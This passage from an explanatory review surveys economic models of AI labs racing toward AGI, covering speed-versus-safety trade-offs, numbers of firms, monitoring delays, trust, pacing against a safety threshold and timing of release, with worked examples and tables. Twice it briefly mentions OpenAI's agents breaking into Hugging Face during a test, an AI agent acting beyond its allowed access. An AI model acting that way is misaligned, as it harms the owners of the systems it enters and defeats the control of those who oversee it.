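The original model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter too, and find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share of responsibility for safety grows. If μ = 1 and overall safety depends 70 percent on the winner's precautions and 30 percent on the loser's, the two bitter enemies who know nothing about their capabilities each lower their safety level from 0.5 to 0.35, which raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 65 percent. This is the public-good problem again, since part of the benefit of each team's precautions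 is to make its rival's victory safer, and a team this hostile gains nothing from that.

### Racing for a prize that is not worth having

In both of these models, a lab gives up safety to gain speed, but neither model includes a budget limit. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Spending on safety lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe, which the paper calls "doom", but delays AGI.

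In one model, spreading the same total resources over more firms makes the race more dangerous. The industry puts a larger share of those resources into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to bring doom.

They also find a critical market size below which each firm expects to benefit if somebody reaches AGI. When there are more firms than that, each expects to be worse off, yet they all keep racing. An invented example shows how this can happen. The winner gets $100 billion if all goes well, doom costs every firm $100 billion whether or not it raced, and the firms are equally likely to win.

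| Number of firms | Assumed chance of doom | Expected prize per firm | Expected loss per firm | Net value per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | $40 billion | $20 billion | +$20 billion |
| 3 | 25% | $25 billion | $25 billion | 0 |
| 5 | 30% | $14 billion | $30 billion | −$16 billion |

With five firms racing, each expects to lose $16 billion, so each would pay up to that much to stop AGI from being built at all. But no firm can stop it by quitting. If one quits and the other four still have a 28 percent chance of causing doom, the quitter expects to lose $28 billion, so it stays in. Dziuda likewise told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it is in the market, so the firm may as well try to win.

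On this reading, chief executives who warn about AI while building it as fast as they can might sincerely prefer that nobody built it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a firm's call for regulation may be self-interested, since common rules can let it keep up without sacrificing safety.

It is hard to tell whether the real industry has passed the critical size, because that depends on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody has measured. Investors clearly expect AI to be profitable, but share prices are little help in estimating that chance, because nobody could collect on a bet that the world will end. Prices therefore mostly reflect the futures in which it doesn't.

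### Does adding labs make things worse?

The fragmentation result suggests consolidation as the obvious policy, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it can improve welfare in some environments. But the result assumes that the industry's total resources are fixed. If closing a firm also removes its chips and its investors' money from the race, or if a merged firm attracts more money than its parts did, the resources per firm also change.

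Models that share an author also give conflicting results on how the number of rivals affects the danger. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), two rivals are the worst case and extra rivals reduce the danger, as long as the prize is no larger than the loss from catastrophe. Players choose how loosely to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make it stronger in the contest, but the loosest choice sets the danger for everyone. A player who is stricter than the most reckless rival gives up strength without making anybody safer, so all players end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the player who wants the prize most.

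The danger can be very large even when the prize is small. Polborn scores losing as 0 and catastrophe as −1. When winning is worth only 0.1 and the contest is very decisive, two players still accept a 42 percent chance of catastrophe in the best equilibrium. Total recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium too. With five players, Polborn's formula gives 32 percent, but this isn't an equilibrium because a player could gain by being about 5 percent more reckless than the rest. Requiring that no player can gain this way raises the figure to about 38 percent. That is still lower than with two players, but extra rivals reduce the danger much less than the formula implies.

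The effect of adding rivals depends on when a lab suffers from its own recklessness. In the invented speed game, a fast lab suffers from its own danger only if it wins, so adding labs makes that less likely. In Polborn's model, the most reckless lab endangers itself whether it wins or not. Adding rivals doesn't reduce that danger, but it makes a small step forward less likely to decide the contest, so the temptation to cut safety shrinks.

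Which model is closer to real AI development depends on whether a dangerous system can do damage without winning the race. The break-in at Hugging Face during a test suggests that it can, at least on a small scale. But that alone does not make extra labs safe. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also assumes that a catastrophe at one lab destroys every lab's stake, and finds that each lab races harder when there are more of them. The number of labs is therefore a poor guide to the danger unless one also knows how they share resources and risk.

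### Resource limits, promises and public labs

Limits on computing power or other resources can raise the chance of doom. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this makes doom more or less likely depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical market size. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms can invest in safety as well as speed.

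Impatience is a likely reason for the reversal. If AGI is worth having, firms hurry partly because they want it soon. Firms with plenty of resources will get it soon anyway, so they can put a larger share into safety. If AGI has negative value, firms have a reason to delay it, but that reason also weakens when AGI is close, so firms with more resources put a larger share into speed.

Dziuda suggests combining the policies by limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can work on both safety and new capability. But if the critical size is two firms and the government subsidizes three, the subsidies will make the race faster and more dangerous.

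A firm can also commit to going slower, and UChicago Harris reports that rivals should respond by slowing down too, which can leave everyone better off. As a rough check, suppose one of the two labs in the speed game can bind itself to a speed before the other chooses. Its best choice is 0.28 instead of 0.33. The rival then slows to 0.32, the chance of disaster falls from 33 to 30 percent, and both labs' expected payoffs rise slightly. Committing to a speed of 0.2 would cut the chance of disaster to 25 percent, but the first lab would be slightly worse off than if it had made no commitment. So in this game self-interest supports only a little restraint. The commitment also has to be binding, because once the rival has slowed down, the first lab would gain by speeding up again.

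The remaining proposal is a government project that puts safety ahead of speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can offer a safer route to AGI and also make private firms more careful. In the speed game, how careful private firms become depends on what they gain if the public project wins. Suppose a public lab with a fixed speed of 0.1 joins two private labs. If the private labs get nothing when it wins, they respond as they would to any other competitor and speed up from 0.33 to 0.36, and the chance of disaster stays at about 33 percent. If a safe public win is worth as much to them as their own, they slow to 0.28 and the chance of disaster falls to 25 percent. A public project that licensed its technology to everyone would therefore do more good than one that kept it secret.

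### Does one winner take everything?

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that the first AI will be so powerful that coming second hardly matters. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this for the race between nations. It questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers, and argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, racing may not be in a country's own interest, and the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model.

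That may be good advice, but it changes the race only if the racers believe it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that we should treat the people running AI companies as basically rational actors who think winning will all but decide humanity's fate. Someone with that belief will cut corners on safety to win, even if the prize turns out to be ordinary. Whether leads in AI have lasted is a separate question about the companies' record.

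Competition can also cause overinvestment when the winner doesn't take everything. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models a race in which the winner takes most of the revenue, and finds that firms still invest too much relative to what society gets back. Overinvestment is a much milder problem than catastrophe, but the finding is consistent with the speed game, where giving the loser half the value only lowered the chance of disaster to 20 percent.

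### Does safety only slow a lab down?

A lab's safety work can improve its product, since customers don't want an assistant that deletes their files. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on quality, and that fierce competition should encourage safety for many types of accident. But it also argues that firms neglect research on rare catastrophes, and it cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. The trade-off in the race models therefore describes research on rare catastrophes fairly well but safety work in general poorly.

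Even catastrophe research doesn't have to delay a lab's next system. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) notes that a lab can take the extra computing power it needs for this research from its customers instead of from capability research. The lab is still worse off because its customers get less service, but its capability dates don't change, so it doesn't fall behind in the race.

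Safety research can fail to reduce the risk of disaster in these models because labs use the whole improvement to go faster. Suppose researchers make speed half as dangerous in the speed game, so that a system built at speed s fails with probability s/2. The two labs respond by doubling their speed to 0.67, and the chance of disaster is still 33 percent. In Polborn's worked example, too, the equilibrium chance of catastrophe doesn't depend on how steeply the danger rises as players loosen their restrictions. Once the labs reach their maximum speed, further safety improvements do lower the risk. A speed limit would bring them to that point sooner, so safety research and limits on speed may work much better together than either does alone.

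### Can a race be a single choice?

Real labs make many decisions over several years and watch each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach the model's equilibrium gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others. But labs could also respond to each other's restraint. A lab could pause for a month to see whether its rival does too, and resume if it doesn't, which is impossible in a one-shot model.

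## Races that unfold over time

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that watch each other and decide at each moment whether to keep developing. Both develop at the same steady speed, and a firm that stops can never restart. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which came two months later, lets the firms change speed at any time. In both models the firms care only about their own profits.

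### One more step

A firm that stops keeps earning from the technology it already has. Suppose one more small step would raise its profits by 3 percent from then on, and carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. The firm stands to gain 3 percent of its value and expects to lose 2 percent, so it takes the step. If its rival stays where it is, the firm stops when

proportional gain in profit from one more step ≤ hazard rate.

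The discount rate drops out, because the gain and the loss are percentages of the same stream of future profits.

For example, suppose two firms split a prize of $1 billion a year by the contest formula from the first section, with γ = 1. Each firm's technology rises by one level a year. The hazard rate is 0.1 times the leading firm's level, so it starts at zero and reaches 0.5 a year at level 5. Under this formula, the proportional gain from one more step is γ times the rival's share of the prize. When the firms are tied, the rival's share is half, so the gain is 0.5 and the stopping condition first holds at level 5.

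Neither firm goes past level 5 if each can immediately see when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh prove this by working backwards. Suppose firm B has already stopped, at level 5 or below, and firm A is at level 5. B's share is at most half, so A would gain at most 0.5 from another step. The hazard rate is 0.5 and rising, so A stops. Suppose instead that both firms are still developing at level 5. If A stops, B is left alone at level 5 and stops for the same reason. A can therefore end the race by itself and keep half the prize. Going on would not be worth the risk even in A's best case, where B stays at level 5 while A pulls ahead.

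There is also a lower bound on how far the last firm to stop will go, at about level 1.6. A firm has least to gain from another step when its rival is far behind, because it already has most of the prize. In the extreme case, which Fudenberg and Koh treat as a monopoly, the rival is stuck at level 0. When the leader is at level t, this rival still holds a share of 1/(e^t + 1), which equals the hazard rate of 0.1t at about t = 1.6. The firms can't agree to stop together any earlier, because each would gain by going on once the other had stopped.

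Perfect information limits the damage in this race but doesn't make it safe. The chance of catastrophe is about one in eight if the race ends at the lower bound and 71 percent if it ends at the upper bound. Where it ends depends on the discount rate and on which firm is expected to give way. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, if both firms expect A to stop first, A stops at about level 2.9 and B at about 3.5, and the chance of catastrophe is about 46 percent. At the start of the race, A's expected profits are worth about $2.6 billion and B's about $3.7 billion. If both had stayed at level 0, each would have had half the prize, a share worth $5 billion, with no danger.

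A more decisive contest moves the upper bound a long way and the lower bound hardly at all:

| γ | Lower bound (chance of catastrophe) | Upper bound (chance of catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.57 (12%) | 2.5 (27%) |
| 1 | 1.63 (12%) | 5 (71%) |
| 2 | 1.32 (8%) | 10 (99%) |

The lower bound falls in the last row because a firm that is well ahead in such a decisive contest already has nearly everything there is to win. A higher hazard rate lowers both bounds, but an upper bound exists only if the hazard eventually rises enough to outweigh the gain from continuing. If γ = 1 and the hazard rate stayed at 0.4 forever, two level firms would never find it worthwhile to stop, so there would be no upper bound.

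### Slow news

If the rival takes time to notice, a firm that stops no longer ends the race at once. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh use simpler profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. The hazard rate λ is constant as long as anyone is still developing. In their illustration α = 0.5, β = 0.25, λ = 1 and the discount rate r is 0.1, which can be read as annual rates. (These numbers break the paper's own condition that r exceed α − β, but the high hazard rate keeps the values finite anyway.)

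Since λ is larger than α, two firms that could observe each other perfectly would stop racing immediately. Each firm's future profits would then be worth 10 times its current annual profit. If both race forever, the multiple is only 1.2. If one firm stops while its rival never does, the multiple for the firm that stops is 0.7, because it loses ground and still faces the danger.

The value of stopping first lies somewhere between 0.7 and 10, depending on how quickly a rival that would follow gets the news. If the news takes a year on average, stopping first is worth 4.7, which is far better than racing. Racing forever becomes an equilibrium only when the average delay is longer than

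(λ − α + β) / (r × α),

which is 15 years here. A continuing race lasts only one year on average before catastrophe strikes, so in this illustration the news would have to be absurdly slow. The firms are so patient, and the danger so great, that even a small chance of ending the race in time is worth taking. Delay matters more when firms are impatient and the technology is less dangerous. With λ = 0.6 and r = 0.3, the critical delay is 2.3 years, compared with an average of 1.7 years until catastrophe. Even beyond the critical delay, there are other equilibria in which both firms stop.

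Faster news creates a different problem, because each firm would rather stop second and gain a little ground while news of its rival's stop is on the way. The result is a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out in the hope that the other will stop first. The shorter the delay, the smaller the reward for holding out. If news takes a month in the original illustration, a firm gains roughly as much by outlasting its rival as it loses from another month of joint racing, so neither has much reason to hold out for long. Fudenberg and Koh prove that once news travels fast enough, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium, and the expected overshoot past the upper bound is at most of the same order as the delay.

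### Doubts about the rival

A firm may also suspect that its rival would never stop, whatever it saw. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", although a firm that sincerely believed there was no danger would behave the same way. Trust here means the probability each firm assigns to the other being rational.

Suppose both firms are due to stop today, but one could keep going until it sees that the other has stopped. If its rival does stop today, stopping on time is worth 10. Waiting is worth 4.1 if news of the rival's stop takes four years on average to arrive, and 6.9 if it takes one year. Faster news therefore makes waiting more tempting, so the firms need more trust to keep to a common date.

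A firm can also stop first, without a shared stopping date, and hope that its rival follows. This works better when news travels faster, because a rational rival follows sooner. When the average delay falls from four years to one, the value of stopping first against a rational rival rises from 2.2 to 4.7.

These two effects usually divide trust into three zones. When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that ends in catastrophe. When trust is intermediate, stopping together immediately and racing forever are both equilibria for two rational firms. When trust is high, stopping first is attractive enough that rational firms are unlikely to race forever. The next table shows how the boundaries move, using the original numbers and assuming each firm gives the other an 8.3 percent chance of being rational.

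| Average delay | Trust needed to stop on a common date | Trust needed to stop first | Equilibria at 8.3% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% | Stopping together or racing forever |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% | Only racing forever |
| 1 year | 12.2% | 11.1% | Only racing forever |
| 6 months | 18.5% | 7.9% | Racing forever is no longer certain |

Cutting the delay from four years to two destroys the only good equilibrium, and nothing replaces it until the delay is down to about seven months. This is how better monitoring can first do harm and then help. (In the last two rows the intermediate zone has disappeared, because stopping first now takes less trust than stopping together.)

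The improvement in the last row can also be quite weak. In the high zone, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most the square of the ratio of the threshold odds of rationality to the actual odds, where a probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p). If each firm gives the other an 8.3 percent chance of being rational and the delay is six months, this limit is 90 percent. With a 50 percent chance and a one-year delay, it is 1.5 percent.

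With these numbers, faster news does harm only when trust is between about 7 and 12 percent, but the range depends on the parameters. With λ = 0.6 and r = 0.3, it runs from about 57 to 70 percent, and two rivals could quite plausibly trust each other that much.

### Danger that outlasts the stop

All of this assumes that the danger ends once both firms have stopped. At the end of the paper Fudenberg and Koh sketch what happens if it doesn't, because the hazard rate depends on the highest level reached and stays there. Stopping then prevents only the extra danger from going further, and the condition for stopping becomes

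proportional gain in profit ≤ increase in hazard rate per step / (discount rate + hazard rate).

In the example with the $1 billion prize and a discount rate of 0.1, the right side is 1/(1 + t). At level 0 that is 1, which is above the gain of 0.5, so a firm would stop immediately. At level 3 it is 0.25, so a firm would go on. If two firms somehow found themselves tied above level 1, stopping would never become worthwhile, so they would keep racing even though they would not have started the race from level 0.

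Greater danger can also make the firms race harder. Adding a permanent background hazard of more than 0.1 a year makes them race from level 0, because they expect to lose the profits anyway. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. In their main model, by contrast, a higher hazard always lowers the bounds. A regulator would therefore need to know whether AI is dangerous mainly while labs are building it or also once it exists. There is probably some danger at both stages.

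The other important assumption is that stopping is permanent. In the August version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh defend this by pointing to the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure. That defense may apply to a lab that shuts down its frontier work, but a lab that slows for three months keeps its staff and chips. If firms can restart, the backward argument for the upper bound fails, because a firm that stops can't count on its rival staying stopped. But each firm can also threaten to start racing again, which may persuade both to stop earlier.

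### Racing against a safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models a race in which firms can restart after stopping. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and in society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. Catastrophe is possible only while the leading firm is above the threshold. It can then happen at any time, even during a pause, until the threshold catches up.

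Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, its speed depends on its position relative to the other firm and to the threshold. If the two firms are level, they race while below the threshold and move at speed g once they reach it. If they are above it, they pause until safety catches up, unless they are so far above it that racing is worth more to them. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up. The leader does whatever is best for it given that the other is racing, which may mean slowing down immediately or after a while.

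Suppose that the hazard rate above the threshold is constant at λ, and that the firms are level and exactly on the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β, and they discount those profits for both time and danger. As a multiple of its current annual profit, each firm is worth

1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

If both move at speed g, profits grow more slowly but there is no danger, and each firm is worth

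1 / (r − g(α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right side is the extra profit growth from racing, and the left side is the danger that comes with it. With α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and g = 0.5, the cutoff is 0.125 a year. The model needs a discount rate above α − β, so r is 0.3 in this table:

| Hazard rate above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which strategies are equilibria |
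|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 5.7 | Racing |
| 0.20 | 4.0 | 5.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.30 | 2.9 | 5.7 | Pacing |

A shared preference for joint pacing isn't enough to make both firms pace. In the prisoner's dilemma in the first section, both labs preferred a joint pause but raced anyway. Pacing is an equilibrium here because each firm immediately sees the other speed up and can match it. A firm that breaks away gains no lead, so it gets the value of racing instead of the value of pacing. When the hazard rate is below the cutoff, racing is worth more than pacing. A firm can secure at least the value of racing by racing alone, so permanent pacing can't last.

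Even above the cutoff, the firms may race. If the rival races regardless, a firm that is level with it can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival advances the frontier just as fast. Only a leader can reduce the danger by slowing, and doing so means giving up profit growth of (1 − g)α, or 0.25 in this example. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until λ exceeds 0.25. When λ is between 0.125 and 0.25, both outcomes are possible, and the firms can be stuck in the worse one, as in the coordination game.

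Even a tiny loss from slowing down alone can be enough to keep firms racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm on the threshold has a small lead over a rival that always races. The firm's value is 0.3448 if it races throughout, and 0.3396, or 1.5 percent less, if it slows down until the rival catches up and then resumes racing.

It can also become too late to cooperate. Suppose that in the table's example, with a hazard rate of 0.2, both firms race for a while and then consider pausing until safety catches up. The longer they have raced, the longer the pause must be, and during it they would still be in danger and their profits would not grow. After about 15 months of racing, both are better off racing forever, although at the start both would have preferred to pace.

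Cooperation between firms isn't necessarily safe either. Fudenberg and Koh also study strategies that depend on everything that has happened so far, and find that patient firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns racing ahead into the danger zone than by pacing. Each firm lets the other race because it expects its own turn later. They also find that low risk can make racing the only equilibrium outcome, but only if firms discount the future very heavily. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the discount rate would have to be above 110 percent a year.

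### Faster safety work and hidden capability

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain in this model, because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall from 0.125 and 0.25 to 0.05 and 0.10. A hazard rate of 0.2, which allowed both pacing and racing at the lower g, then allows only pacing. In the one-shot speed game, by contrast, labs responded to better safety research by going faster, which canceled its benefit.

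How much this helps depends on how the hazard rate changes above the threshold. If it is constant, both cutoffs approach zero as g approaches 1, but they don't if it rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. As g approaches 1, a firm gains less from racing, but it also stays closer to the threshold, where the danger is small. Racing can therefore remain an equilibrium however close safety progress comes to the firms' top speed. With a rising hazard, greater patience also favors pacing, since most of the danger comes later in the race.

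Labs can also build systems that nobody outside knows about. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between developing a system internally and deploying it, at which point the rival sees it. A firm that secretly speeds up has until then to build a lead, and by the time the rival responds it is too late to take the lead away. Pacing now needs a lag that is short enough as well as a hazard rate above the first cutoff. In the example with g = 0.5, the longest lag that still allows pacing is about 4.5 years at a hazard rate of 0.20. At 0.15 it is about 14 months, and at 0.13 it is less than 3 months. Hidden capability therefore matters most when the firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing. From 0.25 upwards, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag. (Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker definition of equilibrium in this part, which does not require threats to be credible, and by that definition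 joint racing is always an equilibrium too.)

They suggest that an outside evaluator working inside a lab could shorten the lag. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster news could do harm because of doubts about whether the rival would ever stop. Those doubts do not arise in this model, because both firms know that the other is rational. An evaluator who reports only how capable a lab's systems are would help shorten the lag but would not reduce such doubts.

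In the model, hidden systems create neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys them. The assumption about danger looks wrong, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. If internal systems are dangerous from the beginning, a firm that races in secret faces the danger before it earns anything, which probably makes secret racing less attractive. Everyone else also faces the danger earlier, and without warning.

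### What the models leave out

Both papers study two firms. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument for the upper bound in *Racing to Ruin* extends to more than two, because the firms stop one by one until all have stopped. But the bound can rise with the number of firms. If n firms are level and divide the prize by the same formula, the proportional gain from one more step is γ(1 − 1/n). In the earlier example, the upper bound rises from level 5 with two firms to 6.7 with three and 8 with five.

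Trust is also harder when there are more firms. If a firm thinks each of its four rivals has a 90 percent chance of being rational, independently of the others, the chance that all four are rational is only 66 percent, and one firm that never stops is enough for the danger to continue. If the danger also depends on how many firms are near the frontier, a firm that stops makes the race less dangerous for those still in it. Fudenberg and Koh suspect this might encourage them to race for longer.

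The firms also know exactly how dangerous each level is, and in the second paper they know where the safety threshold lies. Real labs disagree about both. In the $1 billion example, a firm that believed the hazard rate was half as high would have an upper bound of 10 instead of 5. Between levels 5 and 10, a more worried rival would find it hard to tell that firm from one that never stops. Some danger might also remain at the threshold. Pacing would then reduce the hazard rate without eliminating it, so the firms would need a larger λ before they preferred it.

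Uncertainty can give firms a reason to wait, but it isn't clear whether it leads to earlier or later deployment overall. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), two players learn about a technology over time, and each chooses in every period whether to build it or wait to learn more. A player can also build a less capable version that it understands well, which is safer but less likely to win. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may even deploy too late, because each would like to learn from its rival's experiments without taking the risk itself. They also find that a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early, and that this is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

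Neither paper includes losses to the public. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms took such losses into account. The benchmark in Gan's model omits both outsiders' losses and customers' gains. Because a firm can lose no more than its own profits, a disaster that bankrupts the industry and one that kills everyone deter it equally. In the threshold example, two firms facing a hazard rate of 0.1 have nearly a one in ten chance of catastrophe every year, and both still earn more by racing. They would choose to race even if they trusted each other completely and could see everything the other did.

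## When to release a risky system

The models in the last section are about how fast firms develop a technology. Others are about how long a firm will hold back a system it could release today. Their results differ on whether greater danger makes firms wait.

### The value of waiting and the fear of coming second

Economists call the right to make an investment later a real option. Suppose a launch costs $10 billion, which the firm can't recover, and the product will be worth either $30 billion or nothing, with equal odds. Launching today is worth $5 billion on average. If the firm can find out which it is by waiting a year, it will launch only in the good case and gain $20 billion half the time. At a discount rate of 10 percent, waiting is worth $9.1 billion today, so the firm should wait.

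But a rival might take the whole market during that year. If the chance of this is above 45 percent, launching today is better. Moving early to stop a rival from launching first is called preemption. If both firms plan to launch in June, each would rather launch in May, and the date keeps moving earlier until a firm would do equally well by leading or following.

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary paper without peer review, gives formulas for this. Suppose a system's quality after t years is 1 − e^(−t/2), profits are proportional to quality, and the discount rate is 10 percent. A firm without rivals releases after 3.6 years. With two firms, the first release comes after 1.1 years if the first mover gets 60 percent of the market, and after less than six months if it gets 75 percent. (Qi concludes that both firms release at the early date, but by the same formulas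 the second would do better to wait until 3.6 years.)

### How a shared loss cancels

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, adds a disaster that hits both rivals. Each can pay a cost I to deploy AGI, which is worth V. The system is safe with probability π, and then the leader gets most of V and the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, which in this model means that each rival loses a sum D. The expected payoffs are:

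leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A firm is indifferent between leading and following when the two are equal. The expected loss, (1 − π)D, appears in both, so it drops out:

(1 − 2S)πV = I, or V = I / [(1 − 2S)π].

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Once V reaches this level, each rival prefers leading to following, however large D is. But deploying doesn't pay for itself until the leader's payoff reaches zero, at

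V = [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π].

Between the two levels is what Tan calls the "suicide region", where firms deploy although they expect to lose by it.

For example, suppose deploying costs $10 billion, the system is 80 percent likely to be safe, a catastrophe costs each rival $200 billion (D), and the follower gets nothing. Firms prefer leading to following once V exceeds $12.5 billion, but the leader breaks even only at $62.5 billion. At V = $40 billion, the leader expects to lose $18 billion but deploys anyway, because it would expect to lose $40 billion as the follower. If D doubles, the lower limit stays at $12.5 billion and the upper one rises to $112.5 billion, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which firms deploy at an expected loss.

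Tan lists as a limitation the assumption that both rivals have the same D, but D cancels even without it, because each firm compares two of its own payoffs and both include its own D. How unequally the rivals split the prize matters more. In this example, the region disappears if the follower gets at least 44 percent.

### When waiting changes the danger

The loss cancels only because Tan assumes that a firm faces the same chance of catastrophe whether it leads or follows. Suppose instead that the chance is p if the firm deploys and q if it waits. With S = 0,

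gain from leading = (πV − pD − I) − (−qD) = πV − I − (p − q)D,

so the firm prefers to lead when V ≥ [I + (p − q)D] / π.

If q equals p, D again does not affect the decision. If waiting lowers the danger, a larger D means the firm needs a larger prize to justify release. The table uses the same example, in which p is 20 percent.

| Chance of catastrophe if the firm waits | Lowest V at which it deploys, D = $200 billion | Lowest V at which it deploys, D = $400 billion |
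|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | Below 0 |
| 20% | $12.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 15% | $25 billion | $37.5 billion |
| 0% | $62.5 billion | $112.5 billion |

In the top row, the firm thinks its rival's system is more dangerous than its own, so it would deploy even a worthless system to keep the rival from going first. A larger D strengthens this extra motive, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". In the bottom row, nobody deploys if the firm doesn't, so the suicide region disappears. Tan gets the same formula for a nuclear standoff, where holding fire means survival.

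So a firm's decision depends on what it expects its rivals to do. If a single rival has a 50 percent chance of deploying an equally dangerous system, q is 10 percent and the firm needs at least $37.5 billion to deploy. With four such rivals, each deciding independently, at least one will almost certainly deploy, and the minimum falls to $15.6 billion. More rivals therefore bring the race closer to Tan's case.

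Timing also matters because Tan assumes that safety improves with research, so even a rival that is certain to deploy does less harm by deploying later. If π is 1 − e^(−t/2) after t years of research, the chance of catastrophe is 22 percent for a system deployed after three years and 14 percent after four. For a firm whose rival is a year behind, waiting cuts the expected loss by about $18 billion when D is $200 billion. Tan accepts a similar point when discussing monitoring, noting that a leader that can verify that its rival is far from deploying can go back to weighing costs and benefits in the ordinary way.

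There is a better argument for the suicide region than the cancellation alone. If both firms know that V will eventually be well above $62.5 billion, one of them will deploy at some point whatever the other does. Each then wants to deploy just before the other, which moves the first deployment back to the point where V is $12.5 billion. But D matters again in this argument. Suppose V never rises above $100 billion. If D is $400 billion, neither firm ever wants to deploy unless it expects the other to, so both could hold back forever or both could rush, depending on what each expects. This is the coordination game from the first section, and Tan's model can't represent it because it has no payoff for the case where neither firm deploys.

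In a RAND study, Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misalignment outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan responds that they model the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already underway a rival accelerates by default. Some rivals may behave this way, but that is an assumption, and Tan's result depends on it.

### Why the models disagree about danger

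The same comparison explains why Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion in their main models. In each case, a danger gives a firm reason to hold back only to the extent that holding back lets the firm avoid it.

| Model | What holding back does to the danger | Effect of greater danger |
|---|---|---|
| Tan's main model | Nothing, because the rival deploys at the same risk | None |
| Tan's model with a less careful rival | Increases it | Firms deploy sooner |
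| *Racing to Ruin*, main model | Ends it, once the rival also stops | Firms stop sooner |
| *Racing to Ruin*, with danger that outlasts the stop | Avoids only the further increase | A higher level prolongs the race, a steeper rise shortens it |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Avoids it if the rival also paces, or reduces it if the firm is the leader | Firms are more likely to pace |

The fourth row is a version of the cancellation within a single firm, because a danger the firm faces whether or not it stops gives it no reason to stop. The same is true in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing game for a firm that is level with a rival who always races.

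The models are therefore compatible. A lab that expects a rival to release an equally dangerous system next week is close to Tan's case. If the rival is a year behind, or would also hold back, a larger potential catastrophe is a reason for caution.

### Would a smaller disaster slow the race?

Tan argues that a "warning shot", a serious accident short of catastrophe, would get developers to cooperate, as some people hope, only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for instance by imposing liability. An accident would teach firms that D is larger than they thought, but D doesn't affect when they deploy. If each firm thought itself the safer one, the accident would even make them deploy sooner.

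But an accident can also teach firms that their systems are less likely to be safe than they thought. That matters even in Tan's main model, because an unsafe system wins no prize. If π falls from 80 to 50 percent, the level at which firms deploy rises from $12.5 billion to $20 billion. Small accidents also tend to do the most harm to the firm that caused them, through lawsuits and lost customers. A loss that falls only on the leader doesn't cancel, so if an unsafe system would cost its developer an extra $50 billion, the level rises from $12.5 billion to $25 billion with π still at 80 percent.

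Tan points out that the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of existential risk. That fits the model, but it would also happen if the people in charge didn't believe the warnings.

### Releasing too early

Choi and colleagues model disasters that firms survive and can learn from. Each of two firms can release its system in the first period, which reveals whether it is safe, or test it privately and decide in the second period whether to release it. A firm earns 1 in each period that it has the market to itself with a safe system. If a released system is unsafe, it harms the public, and its developer pays liability and then withdraws it. The rival loses nothing, so the firms have no shared loss to cancel out.

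Suppose each system has a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, the liability is 0.9, and tests catch every unsafe system. A firm that releases early then has an expected first-period payoff of 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.9 = −0.14, and it learns nothing that a test wouldn't have shown. The two firms together would earn the most by waiting.

A firm may release early anyway to gain market share. Suppose a first mover keeps 90 percent of the market when a safe rival arrives, instead of half. This helps only if both systems are safe, since otherwise there is no rival to fend off. The expected gain is therefore 0.4 times the chance that both are safe, which is higher when the systems are similar:

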